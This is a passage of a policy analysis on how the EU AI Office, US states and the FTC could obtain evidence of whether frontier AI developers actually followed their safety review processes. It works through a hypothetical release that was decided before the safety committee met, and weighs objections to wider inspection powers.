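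SB 53's list of people to whom staff can safely report doesn't include outside assessors such as METR, whose dealings with Tomek Korbak are at issue in his dispute with OpenAI. An employee who tells METR that a review was a formality has less protection than one who tells the attorney general. Adding company-appointed assessors to the list would fix this without allowing public disclosures.

The list of protected employees is also narrow. It includes safety testers but probably not a marketing manager who knows that the company booked the advertising before the review. That manager would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects staff who tell the government about suspected breaches of any law.

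The AI Office has launched its own whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but European law may offer little protection if an American employer retaliates.

### New York, Illinois and the pending bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. If the office uses similar methods, it may learn more about how developers make decisions than the law's text suggests.

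Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 has no equivalent and leaves open whether developers followed their frameworks. An audit could answer that question, but much would depend on whether the auditors test how a framework operates or only how it is designed.

Two California bills deal with the people who do the checking:

- SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over injuries, so companies would have a reason to let the certifiers in. They would also have a reason to pick a lenient one.
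- AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and let the public report their misconduct. This might discourage careless audits, but it wouldn't give an auditor access to any company's records.

### The federal government

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony under oath before it sues anyone, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. It has no power to set release procedures for AI. Any case it brings would probably allege deception. If a company tells the public that a committee reviews every release when it doesn't, the FTC could argue that the company misled its customers. The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to them, which may be easier with a business that read the safety framework before buying than with someone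 using a free chatbot.

The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, the six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who reports to a board committee could check who made a decision, but the companies control the terms, and no authority can fine them if they abandon their commitments. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might still face a deception case.

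The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give regulators new powers. For now, federal officials who want a developer's records have to rely on general laws like the FTC Act.

### A release settled before the committee met

Suppose the hypothetical release of 18 June takes place in 2027, when New York's law will be in force. The developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, a subsidiary in Dublin, and an affiliate in London whose managers run the product. It has signed the EU's Code and states in its framework that a safety committee weighs the risks before each release. As before, a product manager's message of 2 June and an advertising payment of 3 June were based on a fixed release date, although the committee did not meet until 16 June. On 2 August, a safety tester tells regulators in Brussels and California that the meeting was a formality.

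| Evidence | EU AI Office | California attorney general | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee papers and minutes | By written request | By subpoena | By formal demand |
| The message of 2 June | By written request, if the company finds it and hands it over | By subpoena, or from the tester if she has it | By formal demand |
| Approval and serving logs | By written request | By subpoena | By formal demand |
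| A company lawyer's memo on whether the model needed review | Possibly | Probably not | Probably not |
| The product manager's own account | Only if the company offers it | Testimony under oath | Testimony under oath |
| Messages between managers in London | Only if the provider holds or can obtain them | Only if the American company controls them | Only if the American company controls them |
| An unrecorded phone call | No record to obtain | Only through testimony | Only through testimony |

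The tester is the quickest source because she could give California a copy of the message the same day. The statute protects her if she reasonably believes the company broke its framework. The state should then tell the company to preserve its records before asking for any, since a company that destroys evidence after such a warning risks court penalties.

A state could issue a subpoena within days, but the company's answers may take much longer or contain little information, as California alleges of OpenAI's. If a company resists, the state has to go to court, and each argument over scope or confidentiality could add months.

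The AI Office can set its own deadline, though the company may ask for more time. In 2026 the Office took 74 days to move from its first requests to specific questions about incidents. At that pace, a first request on 2 August 2027 would lead to a second in mid-October, almost four months after the release. New York's attorney general could demand much the same documents as California's, so a second state investigation would mostly add pressure.

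The AI Office can partly make up for its lack of interviews by asking questions whose answers it can check against documents. For example, it could ask when anyone first told a customer, partner or advertiser that the model would launch on 18 June. The true answer is 3 June at the latest. If the company answers 17 June and an invoice from 3 June turns up, the Commission can bring a case for incorrect information without proving who made the decision. This question is more useful than asking whether the committee made the decision, because the company will say yes to that and may believe it.

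In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has held that legal privilege does not cover communications with a company's in-house lawyers, most clearly in its 2010 Akzo Nobel judgment. If the same rule applied under the AI Act, the AI Office could read an in-house lawyer's memo that a Californian court would protect. Nobody has tested this, and a developer would strongly resist handing over the memo, because doing so in Europe might weaken its claim to privilege in the United States.

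The London affiliate makes inspection harder for every regulator. If its managers chose the date in a conversation among themselves and sent only the result to the San Francisco company, that company can truthfully say it has no record of how the date was chosen. British authorities might help, but they would need their own legal grounds. The AI Office can inspect the Dublin office only if it suspects a breach of the rules for systems, and staff there may know the least about the decision.

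Even complete records of where the decision was made might not establish a breach. The company will say that 18 June was a target and that the committee was free to refuse. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that the company failed to follow its framework, or that its statement about the committee was materially misleading. If the company promised in its framework only that the committee would "review" each release, a one-hour meeting may satisfy that promise. In Europe, the case would be stronger if the company had credited the decision to the committee in its report on the model.

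### The case against wider powers

Some of these gaps would close if the AI Office had the right to interview staff about models, or if developers had to name their decision-makers. Developers have reasonable objections to both measures, and to inspections in general.

Regulators would collect material that rivals and foreign governments want, such as compute plans and model weights. Under the Commission's rules, its experts must keep material secure, and any contract an expert had with an AI provider in the previous 12 months counts in judging their independence. A company can mark business secrets document by document. But no rule can prevent every leak, and Gomez and colleagues accept that deeper technical access increases the security risk. They suggest controlled rooms, tiers of access and time limits. To check decision-making, it is often simpler to ask only for less sensitive records,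 such as approval and access times.

Cost is a weaker objection to audits of governance than to tests of models. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind and the least disruptive to releases, because they need few AI specialists. They also expect the findings to last, since governance structures rarely change. That expectation is doubtful after 2026, when OpenAI alone published a new framework, began revising its old one and put a different executive in charge of compute. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, about three major models would come out between annual audits, so a regulator might need a short check of each release as well as a yearly review.

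Regulators may also lack the staff to use the powers they already have. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced for its task, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. More powers would not help an office that lacks the staff to read developers' replies to its first requests. It could, however, send every developer the same ten factual questions about one recent release and investigate only the answers that conflict. Interviews can also save time, because an engineer may explain in half an hour what investigators would need weeks to piece together from logs.

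Another danger is that regulators will reward formal compliance. If a law requires a named decision-maker, the company may appoint somebody just to sign, like the Samoan directors in the Australian tax case. The paperwork would improve, but decisions would still be made where they were before. Meyer and Rowan would predict this outcome.

Wider powers help only if regulators check whether the person who signed off on a decision actually made it. They can ask her what evidence she had, when she received it and which release she last changed. British financial regulators already question senior managers in this way. A developer can still coach her answers, but it is risky to have her describe test results she never read when the document system recorded who opened them.
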